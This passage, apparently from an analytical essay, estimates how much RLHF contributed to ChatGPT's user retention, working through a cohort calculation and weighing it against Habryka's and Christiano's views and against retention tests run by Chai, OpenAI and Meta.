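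The share is small because most of January's visitors were new, and a visitor counts once however little they liked the answers. In a mature product most users are returning ones. If ChatGPT had kept attracting new people at the same rate, and RLHF had increased the number who stayed by 30% in every cohort, it would explain

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.303} \approx 23\%$$

of the users in the long run. It would explain more if the gain kept growing after the first month, as it did during Chai's test, and less if OpenAI had later found another way to improve the answers.

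A 30% increase in retention lies between what Habryka's and Christiano's positions imply. Few product changes have an effect that large, so the outcomes with and without RLHF would not be "very similar". But ChatGPT would still keep most of its users without RLHF, and the effect on retention alone would not account for the half of the impact that Habryka credited to RLHF.

These calculations hold the number of new visitors fixed, so they probably understate RLHF's effect. People who stop using a chatbot also stop recommending it, and better answers may have made the screenshots that attracted newcomers more impressive. Chai, OpenAI and Meta ran their tests on people who had already opened their products. To measure the effect on first visits, a company would have to give differently tuned chatbots to whole groups of friends or cities and count how many new people each group brought in.
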